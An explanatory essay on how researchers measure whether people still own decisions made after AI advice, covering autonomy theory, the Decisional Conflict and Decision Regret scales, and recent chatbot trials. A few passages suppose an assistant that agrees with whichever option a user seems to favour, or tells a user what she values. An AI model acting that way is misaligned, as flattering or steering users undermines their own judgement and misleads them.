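# Measuring whether people still own their decisions after taking AI advice

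## What does it mean for a decision to be one's own, and why ask the user?

Decision ownership is the degree to which a person has worked out a decision themselves, endorses it and answers for it. Researchers measure it largely with user-reported outcome measures, questionnaires in which the people affected by an intervention report its result themselves. Here the intervention is advice from an AI assistant, a program such as ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude that answers questions in ordinary conversation. People use these programs for office work and homework, and also to decide whether to take a job, end a relationship or move abroad. In *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic classed about 6% of sampled conversations as requests for this kind of guidance.

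In a hypothetical case, Hanna is 36 and has a permanent job in her town council's payroll office. A small software firm in another city offers her a job that interests her more, on a one-year contract. One evening she describes both jobs to an AI assistant, adds that she is bored and that her sister lives nearby, and asks whether she should leave. The assistant sets out some considerations and recommends that she accept. She resigns that Friday and moves six weeks later.

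Whether the decision was Hanna's depends on what "hers" means. The question may be about authorship, meaning who worked out the options, weighed them and chose one. It may be about endorsement, meaning whether Hanna stands by the decision after reflecting on it and on how she came to make it. Or it may be about responsibility, meaning whether she gives her own reasons for the decision when asked and treats the consequences as hers to deal with.

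Small changes to the story show that each of these can occur without the others. Suppose Hanna had spent three weeks comparing the jobs on her own and used the assistant only to look up rents. By spring she sees that she mostly wanted to get away from her manager, thinks this was a poor reason to move, and tells her sister that the manager drove her out. She was the author of the decision, but she neither stands by it nor answers for it. Suppose instead that she asked for a recommendation and followed it without weighing anything. A year later she rereads the conversation, sees how little thought she gave the decision, and is content to have made it that way. When her sister asks for her reasons, she replies that the assistant worked it out. She endorses the decision, but she was not its author and does not answer for it. Finally, suppose she follows the same recommendation just as quickly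 and comes to reject the choice, but never blames the assistant. In her view, she asked for the advice and signed the resignation letter, so the trouble that follows is hers to sort out. She takes responsibility for a decision that she did not work out and no longer endorses.

Real cases are less tidy, because a person can be the author of some parts of a decision and not others. *The rise of the AI gut check* (2025), a Reuters article published by Tuoi Tre News, describes Julie Neis, who was burnt out after three years in San Francisco's technology industry and resolved to move to France. She told ChatGPT she wanted a quiet town with a fair number of expatriates, nothing like Paris, and it recommended Uzès, population 8,300, where she now lives. The wish to move and the criteria were her own, but the town was ChatGPT's suggestion. Mike Brown's friends, priest and marriage counsellor had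 all advised him to divorce, but he felt sure only after half an hour with a chatbot called Pi. He already had the option and the advice, and the chatbot gave him confidence. None of the people Reuters spoke to regretted relying on AI, although Neis, who is 44, found on arrival that most of the expatriates in Uzès were retirees, which ChatGPT had not mentioned.

### Endorsing one's own motives

Philosophers have mostly discussed this question as one of autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* distinguishes freedom, which concerns the ability to act without constraints, from autonomy, which concerns whether the desires that move a person to act are independent and authentic. Nobody stopped Hanna from resigning or staying, so she was free to do either. An account of autonomy has to explain how a desire that moves someone could fail to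 be theirs.

The best-known answer comes from Harry Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. People have first-order desires to do things, and they also have desires about those desires. Frankfurt calls wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act a "second-order volition". For example, an addict may crave a drug, want to refrain from taking it, and want the desire to refrain to be the one he acts on. By taking sides he makes that desire "more truly his own", and he can meaningfully say that the craving moves him against his will. A "wanton", by contrast, may reason cleverly about how to get the drug but does not care which of his desires he acts on. Hanna's wish for interesting work and her wish to stay near her sister are both first-order desires. On this account, her decision to move is her own if she wants the wish for interesting work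 to be the one she acts on.

Frankfurt's theory is about desires and expressly leaves choices and decisions aside, so applying it to decisions takes a further step. His treatment of responsibility carries over more directly. He imagines a willing addict, who could not resist the drug but is delighted to want it, and holds that this man may be morally responsible for taking it even though his will is not free. If someone else had deliberately made him an addict, both might be fully responsible and neither solely so, just as two people who flick two switches for the same light at the same moment are each fully responsible for turning it on. An adviser's responsibility for a decision therefore need not reduce that of the person advised. Hanna can be fully responsible for leaving, whether or not the company that built the assistant is responsible too.

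A skilled manipulator could produce both a desire and the person's approval of it, and this weakness in Frankfurt's account matters a good deal for advice. Gerald Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, also linked autonomy to critical reflection on one's first-order motives and identification with them, but he added that the process of identification must itself meet procedural constraints. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* lists psychological disturbance, manipulation, coercion and unacceptable social conditioning as influences these constraints rule out, and notes that the constraints are difficult to spell out. Calling some conditioning "unacceptable" presupposes a line between acceptable and unacceptable influence, and a persuasive but honest adviser will be close to that line.

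Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, explains autonomy through the person's history. He starts from the observation that no one is self-made and everybody's values have outside causes, so influence alone does not determine whether a value is a person's own. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes Christman's three conditions for being autonomous with respect to a desire. First, the person did not resist the desire's development while attending to it, or would not have resisted had they attended to it. Second, the lack of resistance is not explained by anything that inhibits self-reflection. Third, the reflection is minimally rational and free of self-deception.

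In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman later moved the test from how a trait was formed to the trait itself. He asks whether a person would feel deeply alienated from the trait, that is, want to repudiate it and feel it as an outside constraint, if they reflected on it in light of how it came about. A revolutionary whose devotion to the cause stems only from having been kidnapped and tortured is not autonomous with respect to that devotion if she would disavow it on learning this. Someone who thinks their upbringing was too strict but accepts how they turned out still passes. Suppose Hanna learns that the assistant tends to agree with whichever option a user seems to favour. If she dislikes that but still wants the new job, the choice remains hers. If she feels that the wish to leave was never her own and wants to be rid of it, the choice fails the test.

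Someone can also have mixed feelings without being alienated. Christman distinguishes non-alienation from wholehearted endorsement without regret, and thinks some ironic acceptance of one's own conflicts is inevitable and perhaps healthy. Measures of ownership should allow for such feelings, since Hanna could miss her sister and sometimes wonder about the council job without losing ownership of her decision.

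### Advice and deference

On Frankfurt's, Dworkin's and Christman's accounts, a person can reach a decision with help and still own it. Psychologists who work in self-determination theory, a theory of human motivation, similarly use "autonomy" to mean the experience of acting willingly and endorsing what one does, with or without help. Advice can even help a person act on their values. If Hanna wants more interesting work but has false beliefs about the new job, relying on her judgement alone will serve her aims badly.

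Deference, meaning adopting an adviser's conclusion without working through the reasons, looks more threatening to autonomy but need not undermine it. In *Deferring to Expertise whilst Maintaining Autonomy*, Brown considers patients who depend on doctors and concludes that dependence on experts is not in itself troubling for autonomy. A patient can treat a doctor's word as evidence and judge whether the doctor is a good source of it. Christman makes a more general argument in a note to his 1991 paper. For any process that supposedly subverts autonomy, he can imagine someone who autonomously wants their choices formed in that way. So if Hanna knows that she dithers, and decides beforehand to let a well-informed adviser settle which job she takes, she is still the author of how the choice is made, though she does not weigh the options herself.

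This defence covers someone who decided to defer, but it is much less convincing for someone who drifted into it over an evening's conversation. It also depends on the adviser knowing better. Brown argues that even clinicians' expertise is likely to be deficient in several ways, and the case for expertise is weaker still in Hanna's situation. An assistant may know more than she does about rents or employment law, but it has no better access than she does to how much it matters to live near her sister. Covaci (2019) argues that repeated deference on moral questions is bad to the extent that it replaces practical deliberation, because people who defer neither exercise nor develop their capacity to deliberate. Hanna's choice of job is only partly a moral question, but the mechanism would be the same. Even if deferring once may do her no harm, deferring a hundred times could leave her less able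 to make the next decision.

### Why researchers ask the user

Hanna's conversation with the assistant could be identical, word for word, in the version of her story where she only endorses the move and the version where she only takes responsibility for it. The two versions differ in what she came to think afterwards. In the version where she did all the deciding, the transcript contains a question about rents. Nobody could tell from these transcripts whose decision it was, or even whether she moved.

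Anthropic acknowledges this limit in its own analysis, which used only chat transcripts. It could not establish why people sought guidance, how they acted on it, whether Claude changed their minds, or whom they would have asked instead. In 22% of cases, people mentioned another source of support, such as family, friends or professionals, so part of the deliberation had visibly taken place outside the chat. Anthropic proposes follow-up interviews to address these gaps.

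The philosophical accounts give another reason to ask the user. On Christman's test, ownership depends on how a person would regard the decision on reflection, and a researcher can prompt that reflection and record the result. Users are the natural people to ask about endorsement, because it is their own attitude. They are less reliable about authorship, which is partly a fact about the past that they can misremember or may never have noticed. Frankfurt allows for as much self-deception about second-order desires as about first-order ones, and Christman accepts that people can inspect only a small part of what moves them. Christman also describes a spouse who announces at breakfast that she has been reconsidering the relationship. The announcement shakes her partner even if she ends up more committed than before, and something similar can happen within one mind. Asking Hanna in a questionnaire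 whether she stands by her move may unsettle an attitude that had been stable.

The measurement problem arose first in medicine. Over several decades doctors, particularly in the United States, gradually gave more weight to patients' own choices. For many conditions the evidence clearly favours one treatment, but for others it leaves several reasonable options. A man with slow-growing prostate cancer may choose surgery, radiation or regular monitoring, and two men with the same tumour may sensibly choose differently because one dreads side effects and the other dreads leaving the cancer in place. Survival figures alone cannot show whether either man decided well. Researchers developing decision aids (leaflets, videos and later websites that set out the options) therefore needed another outcome to measure. From the 1990s they increasingly asked patients whether they felt informed and clear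 about what mattered to them, and later whether they regretted the choice. Giving weight to patients' choices still left room for advice. Many people facing a hard choice want a recommendation, so Hanna's request to the assistant is not unusual.

A decision aid is a fixed text that researchers can inspect before anyone uses it, whereas a general-purpose chatbot's reply depends on what the user types, which is usually one side of the story. The patient chooses from a short list of treatments at a known time, and the clinic records the choice. Hanna could have stayed, bargained with the council, waited a year or looked for a third job, and no institution keeps a record of what she did. Questions written for patients about treatment options and support from a clinic may not fit her case without rewording, and a reworded questionnaire has to be tested again.

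Three terms recur in such tests. Reliability is the consistency of a questionnaire's scores. Items meant to measure the same thing should produce similar scores, and a person whose view has not changed should score about the same a week later. Validity is the extent to which a questionnaire measures what its makers claim. Questions about how much Hanna liked the assistant might be highly reliable and still have no validity as a measure of ownership, because satisfaction with a conversation is separate from who made the decision. The effect size d measures how far apart two groups are. It is the difference between their mean scores divided by their pooled standard deviation, which is the typical spread of scores within the groups. If people who took AI advice average 30 on a 100-point scale, a comparison group averages 36 and the pooled standard deviation is 20, the groups differ by a d of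 0.3.

Four kinds of scale bear on decision ownership.

| Kind of scale | What the questions are about | When researchers usually give it |
|---|---|---|
| Decisional conflict | Uncertainty about which option to take, and feeling uninformed, unclear about one's values or unsupported | During the decision or just after the choice |
| Decision regret | Distress or remorse about a decision already made | Weeks or months later, once the person has lived with the result |
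| Perceived ownership | Whether a goal or decision feels like "mine", and how much of it the person produced | Soon after the advice or the choice |
| Self-efficacy | Confidence in making decisions, or in handling tasks of many kinds | Before and after the advice, to measure change |

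## What does a low score for decisional conflict show after AI advice?

The Decisional Conflict Scale is a questionnaire of 16 statements. Researchers who test decision aids for patients have used it since O'Connor published a validation study of it in 1995. A low score means that the person reports little conflict. It may also mean that the decision was theirs, depending on which statements produced the low score.

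O'Connor (1993), in *User Manual*, traces decisional conflict to two sources. Part of the uncertainty comes from the choice itself, because the stakes are high or every option means giving something up. The rest comes from things decision support can change, such as a lack of information or pressure towards one option. Hanna would find it hard to choose between interesting work and living near her sister, however much she knew. But if she was also unsure how often the software firm renews its one-year contracts, someone could have found that out for her.

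Each answer scores from 0 for "strongly agree" to 4 for "strongly disagree". The total is the mean of the 16 answers multiplied by 25, so it runs from 0 (no conflict) to 100 (extremely high conflict). The same calculation on three or four statements at a time gives five subscores, also from 0 to 100.

Suppose two people, Omar and Lena, each ask an assistant whether to change jobs and then fill in the scale. Omar answers "agree" to all 16 statements. Lena strongly disagrees with the three statements about knowing what matters to her, agrees with the four about having made a good decision, and strongly agrees with the other nine. Omar's answers add up to 16 (16 × 1) and so do Lena's (3 × 4 + 4 × 1 + 9 × 0), so both get a total score of 25 (16 ÷ 16 × 25).

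| Subscale | What the statements are about | Omar | Lena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | Knowing the options, their benefits, and their risks and side effects | 25 | 0 |
| Values clarity | Being clear which benefits matter most, which risks matter most, and which of the two matters more | 25 | 100 |
| Support | Having enough support from others, choosing without pressure from others, having enough advice | 25 | 0 |
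| Uncertainty | Being clear about the best choice, feeling sure, finding the decision easy | 25 | 0 |
| Effective decision | Having made an informed choice that shows what is important to one, expecting to stick with it, being satisfied with it | 25 | 25 |
| Total | All 16 statements | 25 | 25 |

Omar and Lena have the same total score, but their answers differ. Omar is mildly positive about everything. Lena feels informed, supported and certain, but does not know which benefits and risks she cares about most. It is a little odd that she also agrees that the decision shows what is important to her, but she might well answer this way if the assistant had told her that the job suited her.

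O'Connor gives two reference points for the total score. Scores below 25 are associated with carrying out the decision, and scores above 37.5 with delaying it or feeling unsure about carrying it out. Omar and Lena, at exactly 25, just miss the lower range. If Lena strongly agreed with one more of the statements about having made a good decision, her total would drop to 23.4, while her values clarity score would stay at 100. In *Japanese Encephalitis Vaccine Decision Aid for Travelers*, a trial with 769 participants, 23.5% finished below 25 and 30.9% above 37.5, so nearly half were in neither group. Both reference points also concern whether people act. Hanna resigned within days, but she could have done so whether or not she had worked the decision out herself.

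Clinics without time for the full scale's 16 statements can use SURE, a screen of four yes-or-no questions that Légaré, O'Connor and colleagues published in 2010. Patients say whether they feel sure about the best choice, know the benefits and risks of each option, are clear about which of these matter most to them, and have enough support and advice. Each "yes" scores 1, and a total of 3 or less indicates decisional conflict. Omar would presumably score 4. Lena would score 3, because she would have to answer "no" to the question about what matters most to her, so SURE would detect a problem that her total on the full scale does not show.

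In other respects, SURE is a cruder measure than the full scale. Cronbach's alpha measures reliability and approaches 1 when people's answers to different items rise and fall together. For SURE, it was 0.54 among 123 pregnant women in Quebec and 0.65 among 1,474 patients considering treatments. O'Connor reports values above 0.78 for the full scale. Of the treatment patients who scored 4 on SURE, 96% had already made their choice, but so had 65% of the 20 patients who scored 0. SURE also has no question about pressure.

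### Which answers bear on ownership

Three of the 16 statements on the full scale come close to describing decision ownership: the person is choosing without pressure from others, the decision shows what is important to them, and they expect to stick with it. The last two are about endorsement, and none of the 16 is about authorship.

A confident adviser can lead a person to agree, without doing any thinking, with several of the other statements, including that they have enough advice, are clear about the best choice, feel sure and find the decision easy. An assistant that firmly recommends the new job and gives five good reasons supplies the advice and much of the certainty, and following a recommendation is easier than weighing two jobs. If a person's answers to these four statements moved from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", their total would fall by 25 points, for example from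 45, in the range associated with delay, to 20, in the range associated with acting.

The three statements about ownership have less influence on the total. A person who strongly disagreed with all three and strongly agreed with the other 13 would score 18.75, well under 25. She would be reporting that others had pressed her into a decision that does not reflect what she cares about and that she does not expect to keep. Hardly anyone would answer so inconsistently, because answers on the scale tend to correlate. But milder versions of this pattern are quite possible, and the total would not reveal them.

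The wording about pressure is also a problem with AI advice, because Hanna might reasonably take "others" to mean her sister and her manager, not the assistant. Even if she included the assistant, it probably wouldn't feel like pressure if it agreed with whatever she seemed to favour. An earlier version of the scale, reproduced in EMERGE's *Decisional Conflict Scale*, had the item "I feel pressure from others in making this decision", which researchers scored in reverse. The current version has only positive statements, so someone who ticks "agree" all the way down without reading gets Omar's 25. If a few items were reversed, that person's answers would visibly contradict each other.

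People can also feel that they have chosen well without understanding the choice. *Informed choice and routinization of the second-trimester anomaly scan*, a national study in the Netherlands, gave the scale to 894 pregnant women after they had chosen to have an ultrasound scan for fetal abnormalities. The researchers classed 376 of them as having made an uninformed choice. These women had a median total score of 18.8, higher than the 12.5 among women who had made an informed choice but still below 25. The medians for uncertainty (8.3) and effective decision (12.5) were the same in both groups, although the distributions differed slightly. The two groups therefore hardly differed in how sure they felt, and sureness is the feeling an adviser can supply most easily.

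Some evidence links the scale to other parts of ownership. O'Connor cites an unpublished thesis by Sun (2005), in which people were 59 times more likely to change their minds for every unit increase in decisional conflict. That figure is plausible only if the unit is large, probably a whole point on the older scoring from 1 to 5, which equals 25 points out of 100. She also cites a 2004 study by Gattellari and Ward of men considering a blood test for prostate cancer. With each unit increase, the men were 19% more likely to blame their doctor for a bad outcome, and the link did not depend on their age or knowledge. People who take responsibility for a decision are less inclined to blame an adviser, so this result ties low conflict to responsibility. However, the men with low scores may simply have trusted their doctors more.

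### What decision aids and chatbots do to the score

The best evidence on the subscales comes from trials of decision aids without a chatbot. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), a Cochrane review by Stacey and colleagues, covers 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants. Compared with usual care, the aids lowered the score for feeling uninformed by 10.02 points (95% confidence interval 7.74 to 12.31, from 58 trials) and the score for being unclear about one's values by 7.86 points (6.02 to 9.69, from 55 trials). Each of these subscales has three statements. Moving one answer by one step, say from "neither agree nor disagree" to "agree", changes the subscore by 8.3 points, so the average benefit was about one step on one statement in each subscale. Decision regret did not differ between people who used an aid and those who received usual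 care (a difference of 1.23 points, with a confidence interval that includes zero).

Other results in the Cochrane review make these lower scores easier to believe. People who had used an aid scored 11.9 points higher on knowledge tests marked out of 100, so their feeling of being better informed had some basis. They were also 28% less likely to passively leave the decision to the clinician. Whether people take part in the decision is closer to authorship than anything the Decisional Conflict Scale measures, and the trials had to measure it separately.

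A fall in decisional conflict means little without a comparison group, because ordinary counselling can produce a very large fall. In *Evaluation of a Decision Aid in Kidney Care Counseling for Older Adults*, average scores fell from 56.6 to 9.9 with the usual counselling and from 43.5 to 9.4 when patients also had a decision aid. After adjustment, the aid made no difference to the total score. In the travellers' vaccine trial, scores fell by about 11 points in both groups, although the comparison group had only consulted a government website. If Hanna's score had fallen by 11 points during her evening with the assistant, a web page about changing jobs might have lowered it as much.

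Three randomised trials reported in 2026 compared patients who used a chatbot built on a large language model with patients who did not. In *Chatbot Use by Patients Seeking Urogynecologic Consultation*, Wood, O'Sullivan and Tunitsky-Bitton (2026) assigned 125 patients with prolapse, incontinence or other urinary symptoms to use ChatGPT-4o before their first visit to a specialist, to use it after the visit, or not to use it. Decisional conflict was low in all three groups and did not differ between them immediately (p = 0.691) or three months later (p = 0.875). Every patient saw a specialist, so there was little conflict left for the chatbot to reduce. The chatbot also did not improve patients' understanding of their diagnosis, contrary to the prediction in the trial's protocol, *Use of AI by patients for understanding* (2024). By three months, however, patients in the chatbot groups were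 more likely than the others to use a chatbot at home.

A chatbot did seem to help in *Conversations in Health-Literacy using AI-Technology in OsteoArthritis (CHAT-OA)* by Lum, Dallas-Orr and colleagues (2026). Before seeing a surgeon, patients with hip or knee arthritis talked to a chatbot that explained their diagnosis with their goals in mind. The comparison group had only the standard visit. In a preliminary analysis of 51 patients, the chatbot group scored 8.3 on values clarity and the comparison group 22.6 (p = 0.041). The chatbot group also scored lower on parts of the scale about benefits, choice and decision making, while differences on the remaining parts were not statistically significant. The significant p-values were all between 0.029 and 0.044, and a few results of that size can easily arise by chance when researchers make many comparisons among 51 people. Still, a conversation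 about a patient's goals would be expected to improve values clarity, and a larger sample could settle whether the benefit is real.

The largest difference in total score comes from the smallest trial, which Tundealao, Heidt and colleagues (2026) report in *Development and feasibility testing of a conversational chatbot supporting genetic education*. The trial included 28 cancer survivors who qualified for a test for inherited cancer risk. Fifteen got access to Alex, a chatbot that runs on GPT-4, draws on material vetted by clinicians and lets users request a test kit. The other 13 got a letter that explained their eligibility and recommended an appointment with a genetic counsellor. After six months, decisional conflict averaged 33.4 in the Alex group and 53.3 in the letter group, which works out to a d of about 0.9. Decision regret was also lower in the Alex group, at 17.5 out of 100 compared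 with 37.1. Tundealao and colleagues left out p-values because the trial was exploratory and too small to test efficacy.

Test results may explain why the Alex group felt less conflict, so the lower score does not show that Alex helped these patients to make up their own minds. Eleven of the 15 people in the Alex group took the genetic test, against one of the 13 in the letter group. By six months, seven of those 11 had a negative result and four had an uncertain one, and Tundealao and colleagues point out that such results are generally reassuring. Most people in the letter group had no result, and some may still have been deciding. The two groups also did not differ notably in what they knew about genetic testing.

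Alex also recommended testing. Some early testers found it too forceful, and one said that it kept asking whether she should be tested. The developers responded by adding an option to take more time and directions for reaching a genetic counsellor. But they also changed the wording from asking whether users wanted a test to telling them that testing was "highly recommended" for their level of risk. This is defensible, because national guidelines recommend the test for such patients, but it makes the score harder to interpret. A firm recommendation could lower the scores for advice and certainty whether or not the patient had weighed the options, and a total does not show which responses changed. Tundealao and colleagues describe the scale as covering how "autonomous" a person feels, but only the statement about pressure addresses that directly.

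### When good deliberation raises conflict

Researchers who use the scale to judge an aid generally count a lower score as a better result. Nelson, Han and colleagues (2007), in *Rethinking the objectives of decision aids*, questioned whether reducing decisional conflict is an appropriate criterion. Good deliberation can raise decisional conflict. Someone who has seen only one side of a choice may feel quite sure, then become less sure after learning about the other. Suppose the assistant had asked Hanna whether she would still want to leave if her manager left first, or what she would do if the firm did not renew her contract. She might have gone to bed less certain but with a much better understanding of her decision. A researcher who measured decisional conflict that evening would have rated this conversation below the one in which the assistant simply recommended the job.

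In *PreCare* (2025), a study of AI assistants that help people plan their future medical care, several participants said that the assistants made them more confident by giving an overview of what to consider. One participant preferred the version without AI, because the assistants had made them realise that they did not fully understand their options, which lowered their confidence and frustrated them. *PreCare* concludes from this that conversational AI should put more weight on empathy. That might make the experience more pleasant, but if the participant really had not understood the options, their lower confidence was more accurate.

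Conflict can also rise because a person learns that an option exists. In *Role of pharmacists in providing information on cancer genome medicine*, a trial that did not involve AI, decisional conflict increased both in patients who received detailed information about genomic profiling from a pharmacist and in patients who did not. The paper suggests that coming across the unfamiliar term while consenting to the study was enough to make the second group hesitate about their treatment.

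Defenders of the scale can reply that its subscales separate useful doubt from confusion. A good conversation should lower the scores for feeling uninformed and for being unclear about one's values, even if the uncertainty score rises. Of 204 men with prostate cancer who answered the SURE questions, for example, 96% said that they knew the benefits and risks of each option, but only 59% felt sure which was best for them. It is reasonable to be informed and still unsure, given how evenly balanced the options can be.

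Subscales can also show where an aid did not help. *Impact of a Digital Decision Aid*, a trial in Hong Kong, tested a digital aid for people choosing between face-to-face and internet-based therapy for depression. Total conflict fell significantly more in the group with the aid than in the control group. The effect was significant on the subscales for feeling informed, feeling supported and having made an effective decision, but not on those for values clarity and uncertainty. The total alone would have suggested that the aid had also helped people work out what they wanted.

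The timing of the measurement also matters. Conflict that rises midway through a decision and falls by the end suggests that the person struggled with the choice. If it never rises, they may not have considered the choice at all. To distinguish these cases, researchers need to give the scale more than once and record how far each person has got in deciding. *Decisional Conflict Scale Use over 20 Years*, a review of published studies, found that most did not report when in the decision-making process they had measured conflict, which makes the scores difficult to interpret. Researchers can record the stage by adding one question with six possible answers, from not having started to think about the choices to having decided and being unlikely to change one's mind. The Hong Kong trial included a measure of this kind, and people who had used the aid had more than twice the odds of being in the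 last three stages.

This reply works well for a person who becomes unsure because they have learnt something, but less well for one who becomes clear because someone has told them what to want. Suppose the assistant had read two paragraphs about Hanna's boredom and told her that she valued growth over security. She might then have strongly agreed that she was clear about which benefits mattered most to her. She could have given the same answer after three weeks of honest reflection, and repeating the questionnaire a month later might produce low scores in either case. Christman's test of autonomy depends on how she would regard that clarity once she knew where it came from, and none of the 16 statements covers this.

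### Using the scale outside medicine

All three chatbot trials are about medical choices. Searches found no trials that gave the scale to people who had taken AI advice about a job, a relationship or a move. The ideas behind the scale do extend beyond medicine. The definitions in *ODSF Decisional Needs Coding Manual* (Hoefel, O'Connor and colleagues, 2020) come from a review of the needs of people making "health or social decisions". *A decision aid to assist decisions on disclosure of mental health status*, the protocol for a trial without AI, is the closest to Hanna's case. The trial is about people deciding whether to tell an employer about a mental health problem, and decisional conflict is one of its primary outcomes.

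To adapt the scale to Hanna's decision, a researcher would have to replace the words "side effects" and also write a list of options. O'Connor always puts this list before the 16 statements, in a question that asks the person to mark the option they prefer. The researcher would have to decide whether to include only staying and leaving or also Hanna's other options, such as bargaining with the council. If the assistant had discussed only staying and leaving, she could sincerely agree that she knew which options were available to her. Her score for feeling uninformed would then be low partly because the assistant had never mentioned the other options.

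## What does regret reveal about who made the decision?

On the evening she consults the assistant, Hanna can report only how it feels to choose. By spring she has lived with the new job, and a researcher can ask whether she regrets taking it. Regret could be evidence for or against ownership. People mostly regret things they believe they could have done differently, and a speaker in Harvard Gazette's *‘Harvard Thinking’: Breaking the regret cycle* (2026) says that regret requires some sense of personal responsibility, which gives it an element of agency that some other emotions lack. If Hanna regrets the move, then, she presumably sees it as her own doing, and her answer might seem to be better evidence of ownership than her certainty was. But people also say "that wasn't me" about choices they regret.

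Researchers usually measure regret with the Decision Regret Scale. *Validation of a decision regret scale* (Brehaut, O'Connor and colleagues, 2003) tested it on four groups of patients who had faced different decisions. People rate five statements from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). Researchers reverse the answers to the second and fourth statements (5 becomes 1, 4 becomes 2, and so on), because agreeing with those indicates regret, while agreeing with the others indicates the opposite. They then average the five numbers, subtract 1 and multiply by 25, which gives a score from 0 (no regret) to 100 (high regret).

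| Statement | Hanna's answer | After reversal |
|---|---|---|
| It was the right decision | 2 | 2 |
| I regret the choice that was made | 4 | 2 |
| I would go for the same choice if I had to do it over again | 2 | 2 |
| The choice did me a lot of harm | 5 | 1 |
| The decision was a wise one | 3 | 3 |

The numbers in the last column add up to 10, so their mean is 2 and her score is 25.

The scoring is easy to get wrong. PhenX Toolkit's *Regret about Healthcare Decisions*, a protocol for researchers who want a standard measure, has instructions that leave out both the reversal and the averaging. Anyone who followed them literally would give a person with no regret (1, 5, 1, 5, 1) a score of 200. The reversed statements are still useful because they help researchers spot a person who ticks "agree" for every statement, which would mean claiming both that the decision was right and that they regret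 it.

None of the five statements specifies who made the decision. The second is about "the choice that was made", which a person could regret whether they, their doctor or an AI assistant had made it. The third comes closest to identifying the respondent as the one who chooses, but it is about what they would do next time. The PhenX protocol introduces the questions by referring to "the decision you made" and restricts the scale to discrete decisions made by the respondent. The questionnaire therefore presupposes that the respondent made the decision.

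People other than the patient can also answer the scale. *Reviewing next of kin regrets in surgical decision-making* lists 13 studies in which researchers gave it to patients' relatives, although its developers had validated it only with patients. One team reworded the statements for relatives and had to specify whose decision it was, as in "I wish she would have made a different decision".

One advantage of the scale over the Decisional Conflict Scale, for Hanna's purposes, is that it has no medical words to replace. The Ottawa Hospital Research Institute's download page, *Decision Regret Scale*, allows researchers to add the specific decision but make no other changes. Diotaiuti, Valente and colleagues (2022), in *The use of the Decision Regret Scale in non-clinical contexts*, gave an Italian translation to 2,534 university students and found that the five statements worked well together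 outside medicine. However, the students were imagining small everyday choices, such as whether to watch a film or clean the house.

A life decision can also harm other people. Block, another speaker in the Harvard discussion, uses "remorse" for wishing one had not harmed someone else and "regret" for one's own inner experience. If the move leaves Hanna's sister to care for their father alone, Hanna might think about this every day and still strongly disagree that the choice did *her* a lot of harm.

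### How much regret people report

Most people report little regret. *Extent and Predictors of Decision Regret about Health Care Decisions* (Becerra Pérez, Menear and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 59 studies of real health decisions. The mean regret score across 44 of these studies was 16.5, and the median of the studies' means was 14.3.

Individual scores can be even closer to zero than these averages suggest. In *More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict* (Becerra-Perez, Menear and colleagues, 2016), research assistants phoned 258 patients two weeks after they visited a family doctor in Quebec or Ontario. The mean regret score was 11.7, but the median was 5: 43% scored 0, 45% scored between 5 and 25, and 12% scored 30 or more. Such low scores leave little room for improvement, which may be one reason the Cochrane review of decision aids found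 no effect on regret.

Some groups score much higher. The mean was 28.8 in *People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret*, a Canadian survey that asked people about their most difficult decision, and 52.5 in *Relationships among social support, decision self-efficacy, and decision regret in colorectal chemotherapy*. The second paper also notes that patients with colorectal cancer tend to be more passive about treatment decisions than other cancer patients, so letting doctors decide evidently does not guarantee a low score. Long, expensive chemotherapy with serious side effects could cause a lot of regret however the patients had decided.

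Researchers have not agreed on what counts as a lot of regret. Hanna's score of 25 counts as "mild" regret in the family doctor study and "important" regret in the chronic pain survey. A person scores 25 by agreeing that the decision was right, wise and worth repeating, and disagreeing with the statements about regret and harm, but none of it strongly. It would be odd to call this important regret, and even more odd to conclude anything from it about who made the decision.

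### Outcome, option and process

Regret can be about the outcome, the option or the process of deciding. Hanna might regret the outcome because the firm lost its largest client in March and did not renew her contract. She might regret the option even though the firm is doing well, because she has found she would rather live near her sister. Or she might still believe she picked the better job but regret the process, because she resigned within days of a single conversation.

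The Decision Regret Scale mixes regret about the outcome, the option chosen, and how the person decided. The statement about harm is mainly about the outcome, and the statements about regretting the choice and repeating it are mainly about the option. "Right" and "wise" could refer to any of the three. No statement is specifically about how the person decided, though regret about that bears most directly on who made the decision.

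*Regret in Decision Making* (Connolly and Zeelenberg, 2002) presents decision justification theory, which treats regret about a decision as a combination of two components. One comes from comparing the outcome with something better, and the other is self-blame for making a poor choice. A person can feel a lot of one and little of the other.

Suppose Hanna spends three weeks comparing the jobs, reading the firm's accounts and talking to two of its employees. She joins the firm, and it goes bankrupt. She has little to blame herself for, but she will keep comparing her situation with the permanent job she gave up. Now suppose she accepts the assistant's recommendation to join without weighing the options, and the firm thrives. She has no better outcome to compare hers with, and nothing prompts her to ask whether she chose well. She would therefore regret only the decision she made herself.

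Outcome bias makes this worse. Baron and Hershey showed in 1988 that people rate the thinking behind a decision more highly when they learn the decision turned out well, even if the person deciding knew the same things in either case. Hanna may judge her own thinking the same way. After the bankruptcy, her three weeks of research may look naive to her, and she may be less willing to call the decision wise. After a success, she may credit herself with good judgement she never exercised.

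The medical evidence fits a mixture of this kind. In the review by Becerra Pérez and colleagues, the factors that studies most often linked to regret included both poor physical health afterwards and decisional conflict. The family doctor study also made a rare direct comparison between patients' regret and how far their doctors had involved them in the decision, which trained coders rated from recordings of the consultations. Moderate to strong regret was about equally common among patients whose doctors scored above 25 out of 100 (12%) and those whose doctors scored 25 or below (10%). Patients' self-reported decisional conflict did predict regret. Of those with a conflict score of at least 25, 22% had moderate to strong regret, compared with 9% of the rest. Hardly any of the doctors involved their patients much, so a study with more variation might find a link between involvement and regret.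 But this comparison gives no support for inferring from a low regret score that a patient took part in the decision.

Careful people may be more prone to regret. In the study by Diotaiuti and colleagues, students who favoured a rational, carefully considered style of decision-making reported more regret about their imagined choices, while those who tended to avoid decisions or make them on the spur of the moment reported less. If that pattern held for real decisions, people who took AI advice might have a low average regret score partly because they had not thought very hard.

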